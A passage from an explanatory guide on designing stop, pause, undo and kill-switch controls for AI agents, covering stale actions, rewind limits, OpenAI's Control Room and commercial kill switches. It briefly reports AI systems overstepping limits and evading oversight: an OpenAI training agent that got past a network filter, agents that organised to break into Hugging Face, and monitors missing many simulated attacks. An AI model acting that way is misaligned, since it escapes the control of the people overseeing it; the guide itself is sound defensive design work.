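The harness should also check that nothing from the first run is still going. Joshi saw other harnesses crash and leave a tool running, so an action whose outcome was unknown finished later. A correct record doesn't help if the framework ignores it. Some frameworks in Khan's tests did this and repeated finished actions when they resumed.

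### Checking an old plan against the world

If the person continues an hour later, the inbox will have changed. They may have used a phone to answer two of the six messages, and a third sender may have written "never mind, sorted". The log accurately records what the assistant did, but it doesn't include these changes.

Plans can go out of date within seconds. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, studied agents that operate a computer by taking a screenshot, working out what to do and then clicking. The screen may change between the screenshot and the click. An action is "stale" if it was valid when the agent chose it but a change on the screen made it invalid before the agent acted. On 100 desktop tasks, each run three times, 17.4% of the steps taken by an agent with a large model were stale.

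To reduce this, Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether the button the agent is about to press is still there. It never chooses an action, but simple rules use its answers to interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel a pending click, or end a wait early. In a colour-matching game, the agent picked the cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to issue the click. By then the squares had rotated, and the click would have hit an orange one. NightWatch cancelled it, and the agent looked again and chose correctly.

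| | Without NightWatch | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Stale steps, large model | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Stale steps, smaller model | 17.2% | 11.8% |
| Desktop tasks completed, large model | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Time per desktop task, large model | 666 seconds | 615 seconds |

Halving the stale steps barely changed how many desktop tasks succeeded, so most stale clicks probably did little harm there. An agent can often notice a wrong click and try again, but it can't undo a sent email.

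Su and colleagues also ran 49 web tasks on pages that change by themselves. When they removed only the check before each click, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, and task success fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. Success varied by about five points between runs of the full system, so the evidence for the drop in success is weaker than the evidence for the rise in actions on changed targets.

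The gaps in this study lasted seconds, and nobody pressed Stop. Much more can change during an hour's pause, so the case for checking is presumably stronger, but the study's figures can't be assumed to apply.

The study also has a warning about what to check. A rival method compared the pixels around the click and elsewhere on the screen, and cancelled the click if they had changed too much. On the web tasks it did worse than having no check at all, completing 33.3% against 39.5%. Su and colleagues blame pages that refresh harmlessly. An inbox changes whenever mail arrives, so a harness that asks only "has anything changed?" would hardly ever continue. Better questions concern the next action:

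- Is this newsletter still in the inbox?
- Has anyone, including the person, written in this conversation since the assistant drafted its reply?
- Has the person changed the request?

The harness should check whether each action is still appropriate just before taking it, rather than checking them all once when the person presses Continue. If six replies are waiting and one goes out every 12 seconds, the last is sent a minute after the first. If a conversation has moved on, the assistant can drop the reply or draft a new one for the person to approve.

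### Three degrees of undo

Some actions are *reversible*, because a second action puts things back as they were. Others are only *repairable*, meaning that a further action can reduce the harm but leaves a trace. The rest are *irreversible*. One email can involve more than one degree:

| What happened | Degree | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant archived 140 newsletters | Reversible | Move them back |
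| The assistant sent a reply with the wrong date | Repairable | Send a correction |
| The recipient read something private | Irreversible | Tell the people affected and limit further harm |
| Priya may have received a reply | Unknown | Find out before choosing |

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper about a harness of the same name, groups deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing together as irreversible. The safeguards it lists are confirmation, cancellation where the tool supports it, a record for working out what went wrong, and refusing to act when a check fails, none of which undoes an action. But a deleted file can be restored if the harness moved it to a bin, and an overwritten file can be restored if the harness kept a copy. Designers can therefore make some actions reversible by preparing in advance, but they can't undo an email's effect on someone who has read it.

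Even a simple undo has complications. The archive may already hold years of newsletters, so the harness must move back only the 140 on its list. If the person has since deleted or filed one of those, the harness should leave it alone. At two newsletters a second, the undo takes 70 seconds, so it needs a progress count and its own Stop button.

The assistant can draft a correction, but the person should decide whether to send it, because only the person knows which of the five replies were wrong. An automatic "please ignore my last message" to all five recipients would confuse those who had received a good answer.

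### Checkpoints and rewind in coding agents

Coding agents have the most developed undo, because most of their work is in files that software can copy. Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the code before each message the person sends. According to Anthropic, the rewind menu lists those messages, and the person can choose one and restore the code, the conversation or both to that point. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

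When a system saves a checkpoint before each message, a rewind returns to the start of a turn. If an agent works well for 50 minutes and badly for 10, rewinding to the last message discards the whole hour. Participants in the Magentic-UI study who wanted to return to the step where the error occurred would need more frequent checkpoints.

Rewinding also misses several kinds of change:

| Change | What rewinding does |
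|---|---|
| Edits made with Claude Code's file-editing tools | Restores the old version |
| Files that a shell command changed, moved or deleted | Nothing |
| Edits by most helper agents | Nothing |
| Edits by the person or another session | Usually nothing, unless they affect the same files |
| Files that the project reaches through a link | Skips them and shows a warning |

The lack of coverage for changes made by shell commands matters most, because agents run these commands constantly. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, written for people who build their own agents, describes the same limit, with checkpoints covering only changes made with three editing tools. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, which documents another coding agent, lists deleting, moving and copying files by command as examples of changes that its rewind can't undo.

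Claude Code offers to restore code only if it has recorded edits to reverse. This avoids showing a button that does nothing, but if an agent deleted files by running a command, without editing any, the menu offers no way to restore them, and the person might conclude that no files had changed. The warning about linked files gives only the number skipped. To learn which ones, the person has to turn on a diagnostic log before restoring. People need to know specifically what an undo left unchanged, as much as they do after a stop.

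Restoring only the code or only the conversation can mislead the model. If the person restores only the code, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist. If they restore only the conversation and leave the code as it is, the files contain edits that the conversation doesn't mention. In both cases, the harness should add a note about what the person restored.

Anthropic also recommends version control, such as Git, which keeps a permanent history of a project. Version control can recover a deleted file if someone had committed it, but it can't withdraw software that the agent has already published or an email announcing the release.

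### Taking over and handing back

A person who takes over shares one keyboard and mouse with the agent, so only one of them should have control at a time. The harness has to let any click in progress finish and discard the agent's planned clicks before it shows "You have control". Otherwise the agent may click while the person is typing.

Products differ in what the AI can see while a person is in control. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, the agent paused when a task required a login and asked the person to take over its browser. The product captured no screenshots until the person gave control back. Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, captures a screenshot of every action during a takeover and warns people not to enter anything they want to keep out of the screenshots. The screenshots are partly for teaching. The person demonstrates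 a procedure, explains it in the chat and then asks the agent to repeat it.

Recording what a person does during a takeover and keeping it private both make sense for their purpose, but the person can't tell from the browser window which one applies. Private takeover is the safer default because missing a demonstration does less harm than recording a password. A product can offer "Show the assistant what I do" as a separate choice and display a clear sign while it is recording.

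A person who takes over to type a password unseen still gives the agent use of the account afterwards. ChatGPT agent's browser stayed signed in to websites from one session to the next, and OpenAI advised people to clear the browser's data after sensitive work. When the person hands back control, the screen should show a message such as "The assistant can now use your signed-in mail account", with a button to sign out first.

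#### Giving control back

A short takeover can go smoothly. A reviewer for Android Authority asked ChatGPT agent to buy the ingredients for a pizza, and Walmart's site required a check that the visitor was human. The reviewer took control, passed the check in about ten seconds and handed control back, and the agent continued at once. OpenAI warned that this didn't always work, and that the agent might have to set up the run again or ask the person to repeat the takeover.

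The reviewer's change was easy to detect because the shop's page replaced the check. A change may be harder to detect in a mailbox open in a browser, where the person might answer Priya by hand and return to a message list that looks exactly as it did before. If the agent then continues from its old plan, Priya gets a second answer. When the person hands back control, the harness should take a new screenshot, compare the Sent folder with its list, and invite the person to add a line about what they did. Feng and colleagues treat rollback and follow-up after a takeover as an open design question, and none of these products' documentation fully answers it.

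Users should have to press a button to hand control back to the AI. A person who stops typing may be reading or looking for their bank card. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry reports that the agent could in some cases proceed by itself when it asked for feedback and got none. That may be acceptable for a question about pizza toppings, but if the user does nothing during a takeover, the task should stay paused. The screen also needs an "End task here" button beside "Give back", because some of the people Guo and colleagues studied usually finished the task themselves.

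### What the model should be told

Joshi sorts the ways a tool call can end into 13 classes, each with its own message to the model. These matter most after a stop:

| Outcome | In the inbox | What to tell the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Five replies | Sent |
| Partly finished | The archiving call | Stopped after 140 of 300 |
| Never ran | Six replies | Did not run. Nobody refused it |
| Uncertain | The reply to Priya | Outcome unknown. Check before repeating |
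| Question withdrawn | An approval request open at the stop | Did not run. Nobody answered, so you may ask again |
| Refused | A reply the person rejected | The person refused. Not sent. Do not try another way |

Separate wording for "did not run" and "refused" keeps the model from avoiding replies that nobody refused. It also protects real refusals, because if the harness reports a refusal as an interruption, the model may try again to send what the person rejected.

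Joshi recommends that a refusal also identify its source, such as the person, a rule or a safety check, because a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. Whether clearer wording prevents them is an open question, so the harness still has to block the refused action.

The model can wrongly conclude that the user refused a request. If someone quits the program while an approval question is open, the program may answer "cancel" as it closes, and after the restart the model takes this as a refusal. Joshi's own harness failed a test of this case.

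A harness can sometimes leave an event out of the agent's history. On the desktop tasks, NightWatch removed each cancelled click from the history and gave the agent a new screenshot. On the web tasks, Su and colleagues had it send the agent a message that "the screen changed before your action could run", so that the agent would keep what it had read on the old screen. Removing the click was harmless because it never happened, but a harness should never remove an action that may have had a side effect.

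The model also needs to know what the person has done since the stop. If they continue the inbox task after an hour, the harness could add this note:

> The person stopped this task at 10:14 and continued it at 11:20. You archived 140 of 300 newsletters and sent 5 replies. The reply to Priya may have been sent, so do not resend it. You did not send six replies, but nobody rejected them. Since the stop, the person has answered two of those six messages by hand.

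Without the last sentence, the model would probably send all six.

### How long a paused task can wait

A task can stay paused as long as its parts are still valid, but some parts go out of date sooner than others. If an assistant was archiving newsletters and drafting replies, it can still archive the newsletters next week, but a reply that suggests meeting "tomorrow" is wrong after a day. When the person returns, the assistant can continue archiving after a simple check and ask them to reread the replies. If the product deletes saved tasks after a certain time, the screen should show the deletion date, and the summary should remain available after the task is deleted.

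Unanswered approval questions raise the same issue. The harness can treat silence as a refusal after a time limit, which ends the wait but answers on the person's behalf. It can also wait indefinitely, as four of the five harnesses that Joshi compared on this point do, or wait and send one reminder. For an email, waiting with a reminder is best, because a longer delay only means a later reply.

Waiting can also cost money. Model providers often keep a processed copy of a conversation for a short time and charge less for reusing it. Joshi notes that after a long pause, the copy is gone and the person pays for the whole conversation again. This expense can matter for a job with a very long history, but it does not justify hurrying someone into continuing.

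A task may also resume when nobody is there, for instance when a usage limit resets overnight. Joshi argues that a message from the harness shouldn't carry the authority of a person who left hours ago. In that design, an overnight job resumes with restricted permissions and runs only commands that an existing rule allows. A task that a person deliberately paused should stay paused until they press Continue.

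#### When logins expire

Logins often expire during a long pause. When the assistant continues, the mail service rejects its first request, and the harness has to treat this as a login problem, not a temporary fault. Joshi's rule is to renew the login once, try a replacement key once and then stop, with a message showing which login failed and where to fix it. Repeating the same request would be useless, and some services lock an account after too many failures.

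The harness should test the login before the first action rather than run into a problem halfway through. It can't even complete its checks without a login, because it needs access to the mailbox to find out whether Priya's reply went out. The screen could show "Sign in to your mail to continue. 160 newsletters and 6 replies are waiting, and 1 reply needs checking." After signing in, the person should still have to press Continue, because they may only want to look at the summary.

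An expired login and a revoked one can produce the same error. Someone who couldn't reach the Stop button may have revoked the assistant's access in their mail settings, and a harness that then switches to another stored key would override the only stop that worked. Unless the harness can tell that the login expired, it should ask the person before using another key.

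## Stopping several agents or an organisation's agents

Someone who uses agents every day may have several tasks running at once, and one task may involve more than one agent. Their employer may have dozens more agents running. Pressing Stop could mean ending the current answer, part of the task, the whole task, everything the person has running, or every agent in the company.

A *helper agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. Suppose the inbox assistant gives the newsletters to one helper and the replies to another, and the person presses Stop after 70 seconds because a reply looks wrong. If the button ends only the reply helper, no more replies start, but the archiving continues until it has covered all 300 newsletters, which some people would want. Nobody would want the button to end only the main assistant, because both helpers may then keep working with no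 agent left to collect their results.

### Making the scope visible

A simple rule is that each Stop button ends the thing beside it and everything that thing started.

| What the person wants to end | Where the control goes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| This answer | Beside the text | Stop writing |
| One helper agent | Beside that helper in the task's list | Stop archiving only |
| This task and its helpers | Beside the task's status | Stop tidying inbox |
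| Everything one person has running | Above their list of tasks | Stop all 3 of my tasks |
| Every agent in the company | On a separate page for administrators | Stop all 50 company tasks |

The number in the label is useful because people forget what they have running. Someone who expects one task and sees "3" can check the other two before pressing the button.

A request to stop one task names that task, but the harness should treat a request to stop everything as a rule that nothing in the group may run. If the request only lists the tasks on the screen, it won't stop a task that starts a second later.

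Helpers can escape a stop in the same way, because an agent may start a new one while the stop is in progress. The harness should block new helpers before it ends the existing ones. Every helper, including those started by other helpers, should carry the original task's identifier. If a person stops just one helper, the harness should tell the main agent that a person did it. Otherwise the main agent may treat the helper as crashed and start a replacement.

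When three tasks are running, a spoken "stop" may not make clear which ones the user means, because it isn't attached to a task on the screen as a button can be. The assistant can pause all three and ask which to continue. If the user meant to stop only one, the other two are delayed by a few seconds.

### Scheduled runs and automatic restarts

Agents often start automatically. The inbox assistant might run every morning at seven, or whenever a new message arrives. Many servers also have a program that restarts software after a crash, and it can restart an agent that someone killed deliberately if it can't distinguish that from a crash.

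| What could start the work again | After someone stops one run | After someone stops everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's scheduled run | It goes ahead unless the person turns it off | It waits until someone lifts the stop |
| A new message that triggers the agent | It starts a new run | It waits in a queue |
| A program that restarts crashed software | It leaves this run alone | It starts no agents |

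A person who stops today's tidy-up may be surprised when the assistant starts again at seven the next morning. The stop summary can prevent the surprise with a line such as "Next tidy-up: tomorrow at 7:00", beside buttons to skip that run or turn off the schedule.

A company-wide stop should stay in force until someone deliberately lifts it. If that takes three days, an assistant with a daily task will have missed three runs. Doing all three at once would be pointless or harmful, so the assistant should run the task once, after the same checks as for any resumed task.

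While the stop is in force, everyone it affects should see who imposed it and whom to ask about it. An employee who sees only that the assistant won't start may reinstall it or switch to one the company doesn't control.

### What "stop all" reached

One status line can't describe the result of a stop that covers 50 tasks. An administrator might need something like this:

> **Stop all: 44 of 50 tasks stopped. 6 need attention.**
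>
> Still stopping: 3 tasks, each waiting for an outside service
>
> No answer: 2 tasks, on laptops that have lost contact
>
> Can't stop from here: 1 task, which a supplier runs. Call the supplier
>
> On hold: 12 scheduled runs

The three groups need different responses. The administrator can wait for the first group, but a laptop that has lost contact may still be editing files. The stop command has to stay pending until that laptop reconnects, then take effect before its agent does anything else. For the supplier's agent, the administrator has to phone the supplier, so the screen should include the number.

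The list must name each task and its owner as well as give totals. When two tasks have not responded, the administrator can worry less if both only sort photographs, but should ring the bank if one of them pays invoices.

A list can also miss agents. If an employee has installed an agent that the company doesn't know about, the screen could show "50 of 50 stopped" while that agent keeps sending email. The label "Stop all listed agents" would therefore be safer than "Stop all agents". CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, says its Falcon Guardian software finds both approved and unapproved agents on Windows and Mac computers, and lists which are running or dormant and who deployed them. That is the right information for a "stop all" page, but a buyer should test CrowdStrike's claim by installing an agent without telling anyone.

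### OpenAI's Control Room

A company can also require running agents to request permission to continue, so that it can stop them without finding each one. OpenAI announced a system of this kind on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks jobs that use models across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can quickly stop them.

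Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives a detailed account of the steps:

1. When a job starts, it asks Control Room for an identifier, called a `job_id`.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room before it answers.
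4. If someone has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

One job may use several models on several engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. The stop refuses requests by job identifier, so it applies to every model the job tries. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that other jobs continue as normal. An engineer can order the stop, and an automatic monitor can order it without waiting for a person.

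OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own experiment code and change it constantly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the engines have far fewer and more uniform routes through their code, so one check there can cover every research request, and a badly written experiment can't bypass it. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that someone has started without the check, by accident or on purpose.

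#### The 35 seconds

A stopped job may continue to get output for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache of recent permissions, which the engines use to avoid checking with Control Room every time. A cached permission can remain in use briefly after Control Room would no longer grant it. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI's 35-second stopping time excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In its introduction, OpenAI counts from "a decision to intervene", but in its more exact statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, it counts from when Control Room receives the instruction.

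In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. A monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and people were unsure whether to stop it. According to Diario TI, someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. A 35-second switch would have done little to shorten that delay unless someone had pressed it sooner.

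#### What keeps running

Control Room cuts off the model's output, but the program using the model may continue, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In the inbox example, if the model requests one reply at a time, two or three more could go out during the 35 seconds. If it requested the archiving and all 12 replies at the start, the harness needs nothing more from the model, and could archive all 300 newsletters and send every reply after the stop had taken effect.

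A product that copies this design therefore also needs a stop in the harness and a check before each action. The administrator's screen should first show "No new model output", then change to "Stopped" only after the tools have reported back.

#### When the switch itself fails

If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again, which engineers call failing closed. At the time of the announcement, it already applied to all research jobs using OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

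Failing closed prevents an attacker from making every agent unstoppable by disabling the control service, but it also means that one fault can halt them all. Delaying an email rarely does harm, but a building's heating in winter needs a safe fallback that works without the model, such as holding the last temperature setting. When the control service is down, people should be able to see that, or they may think someone stopped their agent for misbehaving.

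Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. ChatGPT users don't get a new button, and OpenAI says it has separate ways to take its public models out of service quickly. Clubic notes that no independent body has published an assessment of the system. CIOL reports that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### Products for other companies

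CrowdStrike launched a commercial product, AI Kill Switch, in the same month. CrowdStrike claims in its press release that an authorised administrator can stop an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the company's network. The product records every action for later review.

The press release qualifies the first claim by saying that the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". A gateway is a server that a company's requests to AI models pass through, and an endpoint is a device such as a laptop. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that at launch the product could block an agent's access to models through the gateway, but controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still to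 come. CrowdStrike (2026) likewise describes the product as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

| | Control Room | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an agent | OpenAI's staff and its automatic monitors | An authorised administrator at the customer |
| What it cuts off now | Model output for one job | Model access through the gateway |
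| What the maker claims beyond that | Engines refuse everything if the service fails | No relaunch on chosen computers, and no access to the company's network |
| Where it applies | OpenAI's research | Companies that use Falcon Guardian |

At launch, the product's confirmed function was closer to Control Room than the words "terminate the agent" suggest, and it probably leaves the same gap for actions the model has already ordered. A buyer should ask which of the three promised effects work today, and on which devices. The buyer should also test the relaunch block on more than one machine, because if it covers only the computer the administrator chose, the same agent may be able to start on another.

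MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several other products. Straiker's product lets people suspend a single agent, withdraw its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security's product disables individual agents without disturbing other AI work, and Trust3 AI's can activate automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

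In the inbox case, withdrawing access to the mailbox would work better than cutting off the model, because it can block both the archiving and the replies. An administrator who does this should keep a separate, read-only way to check on the sixth reply.

### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks these products address the easier half of the problem. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," Parnes says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Security teams have to notice the harm, identify the agent in time and prove afterwards what it did.

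Automatic monitors help only partly. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and didn't catch half of them in any trial. These results are a good reason not to rely on a monitor to trigger a stop, although they don't measure the detection rate in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed the attacks for the test.

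Identifying the agent is partly a design problem. If 50 tasks all send email through one shared account, nobody can tell from the mail server's log which one wrote to the wrong customer. Each agent should have its own login, and the log should record which task took each action and who started that task.

Sometimes many agents cause harm together. Clubic reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents organised themselves to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. An administrator can't stop that many agents one by one, and needs to be able to select them by something they share, such as an experiment, a login or the system they are using. For example, when somebody can see damage in a mailbox but doesn't yet know the cause, a practical first step is to pause every agent with access to it.

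### What a wide stop costs

Stopping agents that are doing nothing wrong holds up useful work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered the other jobs one by one. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research.

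A rough calculation can help a company decide when a wide pause is worthwhile. Pausing 50 tasks for ten minutes loses a little over eight hours of agent time. In those ten minutes, an agent that sends one email every 12 seconds, as the inbox assistant does, would send 50 emails. If the emails are to customers and may contain private information, the pause is worth the lost time. If the agent is only archiving newsletters, it would be better to find the right task first.

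The first press of the stop control should pause the work wherever the software can do so safely. The administrator can then end only the bad task and resume the others as soon as each is found to be harmless, starting with those that somebody is waiting for. A pause also makes people less afraid of raising a false alarm, so they may press sooner.

### Who may press

People should always be able to stop their own tasks. It is harder to decide who should control wider stops, because someone could sabotage a company by halting all its agents. CrowdStrike leaves the decision to an authorised administrator, who may be asleep when a stop is needed. OpenAI also lets a monitor decide in serious cases, but the monitor may be wrong.

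A sensible compromise is to let more people pause agents than restart them. A support worker who sees an agent emailing the wrong customers could pause every agent that uses the customer mailbox, but only the agents' owner or an administrator could restart them. The log would show who paused the agents, which discourages misuse without slowing down honest users.

The confusion at OpenAI in September is a good reason to also settle in advance what happens if nobody decides. A company could have the job pause automatically if no one has dismissed a serious alert after, say, 15 minutes. The alert should show the countdown and two buttons, "Pause now" and "Keep running". Anyone who chooses "Keep running" should have to give a reason.

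#### When a government orders the stop

The AI Kill Switch Act would let US federal officials require a company to disable an AI model that they judged capable of catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill after the Hugging Face incident, and at last report it was still pending in the House of Representatives. Reuters also describes a separate proposal by six House members from both parties to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

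OpenAI told lawmakers in a letter that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports. Congressman Greg Casar objected that the letter didn't include a log of the attack.

Unlike any of the buttons above, a government order under the bill would disable a model for every job using it. Control Room, for example, stops one job, whichever model it uses. After an order, agents at thousands of companies could halt mid-task without anyone there having pressed Stop. Many harnesses switch to a backup model when the first one fails, and they might do so after such an order without telling anyone. It would be better for the inbox assistant to pause, show that its model has been withdrawn, and let the person decide whether another model should send the remaining replies.

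## Testing the controls and meeting legal requirements

A Stop button can work in a demonstration and still fail one press in ten, so pressing it once is not enough of a test. A useful test repeats the press at moments when stopping is difficult, and compares what the screen shows with a record that the AI can't edit. It also checks whether people understand what the button does. European law will soon require a way to stop some AI systems, so regulators may also want to see the results.

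### Setting up the test

The inbox assistant needs a test mailbox with 300 newsletters and 12 messages to answer, and a mail server that the team controls. Each run then follows the same steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure before the first run.
2. Have the mailbox and mail server record every change in one log, separate from the harness's own records, that numbers the entries in order. The harness adds an entry when it accepts a stop.
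3. Replace the model with a script that makes the same tool calls every time.
4. Hold the task at the chosen moment and have a program press Stop.
5. Keep recording for at least 90 seconds after the screen shows "Stopped", in case the archiving tool is still working through the list.
6. Check that no program started by a tool is still running, and compare the stop summary with the log.

The first step matters because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. The log needs numbers because two events can have the same timestamp. Joshi warns that a test becomes unreliable if it counts an action as "after" the stop when both happened in the same millisecond.

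The log must record what happened in the mailbox. Joshi's harness passed its test that no new tool starts after a stop, but it let a command that was already running finish.

The team also needs to know that the test can fail. Joshi planted small mistakes in the harness to see whether the tests detected them, and swapping two results made 20 checks fail. For the inbox, someone could remove the line that makes the archiving tool check for a stop, and if the test still passes, it isn't testing the stop.

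Finally, the team should repeat a smaller set of runs with a real model and the finished app. In Joshi's project, tests passed even though the installed app worked incorrectly. In one case, this happened because a simulated clock hid a real wait. Tests in one mode are also weak evidence about another. Joshi's default test run covered only one of the harness's two modes, and 32 recorded comparisons for the other were failing unnoticed.

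### When to press Stop

Joshi's test list covers every moment in this table except the last. A *hook* is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call.

| Moment | How to hold it open | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first request to the model | Delay the request | The model receives nothing, and the summary says that nothing started |
| While text is arriving | Pause the scripted model halfway through a sentence, then halfway through a tool call | The screen marks the text as stopped, and the half-written call never runs |
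| While an approval question is open | Press Stop, then Allow | Allow has no effect, and the harness tells the model that nobody refused |
| While a hook is running | Use a slow hook | The action after the hook doesn't start |
| During a tool call | Stop at newsletter 140, with the mail server withholding one confirmation | Archiving ends, and the summary lists that reply as uncertain |
| While waiting to retry | Have the scripted model report that it is overloaded | The harness sends no second request and doesn't switch to a backup model |
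| Just as the task ends | Press as the last reply is confirmed | The task has one recorded ending, and the press doesn't stop the next task |

The team also has to vary the kind of work and the way people stop it. Four kinds of work (a text answer, archiving, sending email and a background job), four ways to stop it (mouse, keyboard, phone and voice) and these seven moments make 112 combinations. Testing each combination 30 times would take 3,360 runs.

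Splitting the test into two parts makes it manageable. All four routes should deliver the same stop request to the harness, so a program can send that request directly for the repeated runs. That leaves at most 28 combinations of moment and type of work, or 840 runs, and fewer in practice because a text answer involves no tool call. People or test devices can then try each route a few times at each moment to check that one press produces one request for the right task.

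### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong.

*Time to acknowledgement* is the time between the press and the first visible change in the button. A simple way to measure it is to film the screen in slow motion. At 240 frames a second, each frame lasts about four milliseconds.

*Time to the last side effect* is the time from the press to the last change in the mailbox or mail server. A late side effect isn't a failure if the action was already under way at the time of the press, as the sixth reply was.

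*Actions begun after the stop* is the number of actions that begin after the harness records the stop, and it should be zero. Actions that begin between the user pressing stop and the harness recording it need a separate count, because they reflect how long the request took to arrive. A faster route to the harness would reduce them.

Testers count *errors in the summary* by comparing it with the log item by item. Comparing only totals would miss some errors, because a summary that lists one newsletter as archived when it wasn't, and leaves out another that was, still shows the correct total of 140. The comparison covers all 312 items, and "possibly sent" counts as correct only for a reply whose confirmation the test server withheld, so a harness can't pass by calling everything uncertain.

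### How many runs are enough

Suppose Stop fails with probability *p* on each press. The chance of *n* presses in a row all working is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean runs, with no failures | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
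| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Thirty test runs without a failure can't support a claim that Stop works 99% of the time. A button that fails on 1% of presses would pass all 30 about three times in four. Thirty runs will usually expose a more common fault, since a button that fails on 10% of presses would pass all 30 only 4% of the time.

Khan applies the same reasoning to how often models group risky tool calls with harmless ones. If a model did this in 3% of runs, a test of 100 runs would have nearly a 5% chance of finding no cases.

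The difference between a 9.5% and a 1% failure rate is noticeable in daily use. Joshi's logs of about three weeks of one person's work include 40 turns that the person stopped. About four of those stops would have failed at the 9.5% rate, while at 1% most people who pressed Stop that often would have seen no failures.

If a run fails, the team should find the cause, fix it and start the count again. If the team ignores the failure and continues until 299 runs have passed, its claim of a failure rate below 1% is false. A team that wants to allow for one failure has to decide that in advance, and needs 473 runs to make the same claim.

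Adding up results from different tests can also mislead. If ten combinations each have 30 clean runs, the 300 runs together support a claim that the average failure rate is under 1%, but one combination could still fail far more often. Each combination where a failure can't be undone, such as stopping an email, should get the full 299 runs.

#### Faults that depend on timing

Repeated runs matter most for *races*, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. For example, a press of the stop button might be too late if it arrives in the five-millisecond gap between the harness's check for a stop and the start of the next reply.

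The assistant sends a reply every 12 seconds, so about one in 2,400 presses at random times would land in the gap. Even 299 test runs would probably miss it, but a product with 100,000 stops a day would hit it about 40 times daily.

Races therefore need two kinds of test. In the first, the tester forces the order of events. Joshi's test server can hold back a reply until a chosen event has happened, so the tester can put the stop in the gap every time. In the second, a program presses Stop at many times to find races nobody thought of. Some of those presses should come just after something appears on the screen, when people tend to react.

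One stop test had a single unexplained failure in ten runs, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Because so few runs give such an imprecise estimate, Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook tests 30 times. Running the tests on another computer can expose more races because it changes the timing. Khan reproduced every result in at least three separate environments.

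### Testing with people

Software tests can't show whether anyone will press the stop button in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with studies of people at work. A checklist might include "There is a stop button", which is easy to verify but doesn't show whether people use the button well. In a study, people would supervise the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and corrected bad decisions properly.

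Langer and colleagues propose this approach but don't report a trial of it. They point out that such studies are expensive, need people trained in research methods, and may produce findings that don't apply to other settings. A small product team can still run a modest version with 20 people who resemble its users and haven't worked on the product.

#### Do people understand the button?

Each person watches the assistant work on the test mailbox, which freezes after 70 seconds. Before the person presses anything, the researcher asks them what will happen to the archived newsletters, the sent replies and the work that hasn't started. The questions should be open, because a list of answers would give people ideas they didn't have.

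The person then presses Stop and reads the summary. The researcher hides the screen, asks what has happened, what hasn't, and whether anything needs checking, and compares the answers with the log. The most serious mistakes are believing that Stop withdrew the sent replies and overlooking the uncertain one, so the team should count these separately instead of averaging them with the others.

#### Do people notice when it goes wrong?

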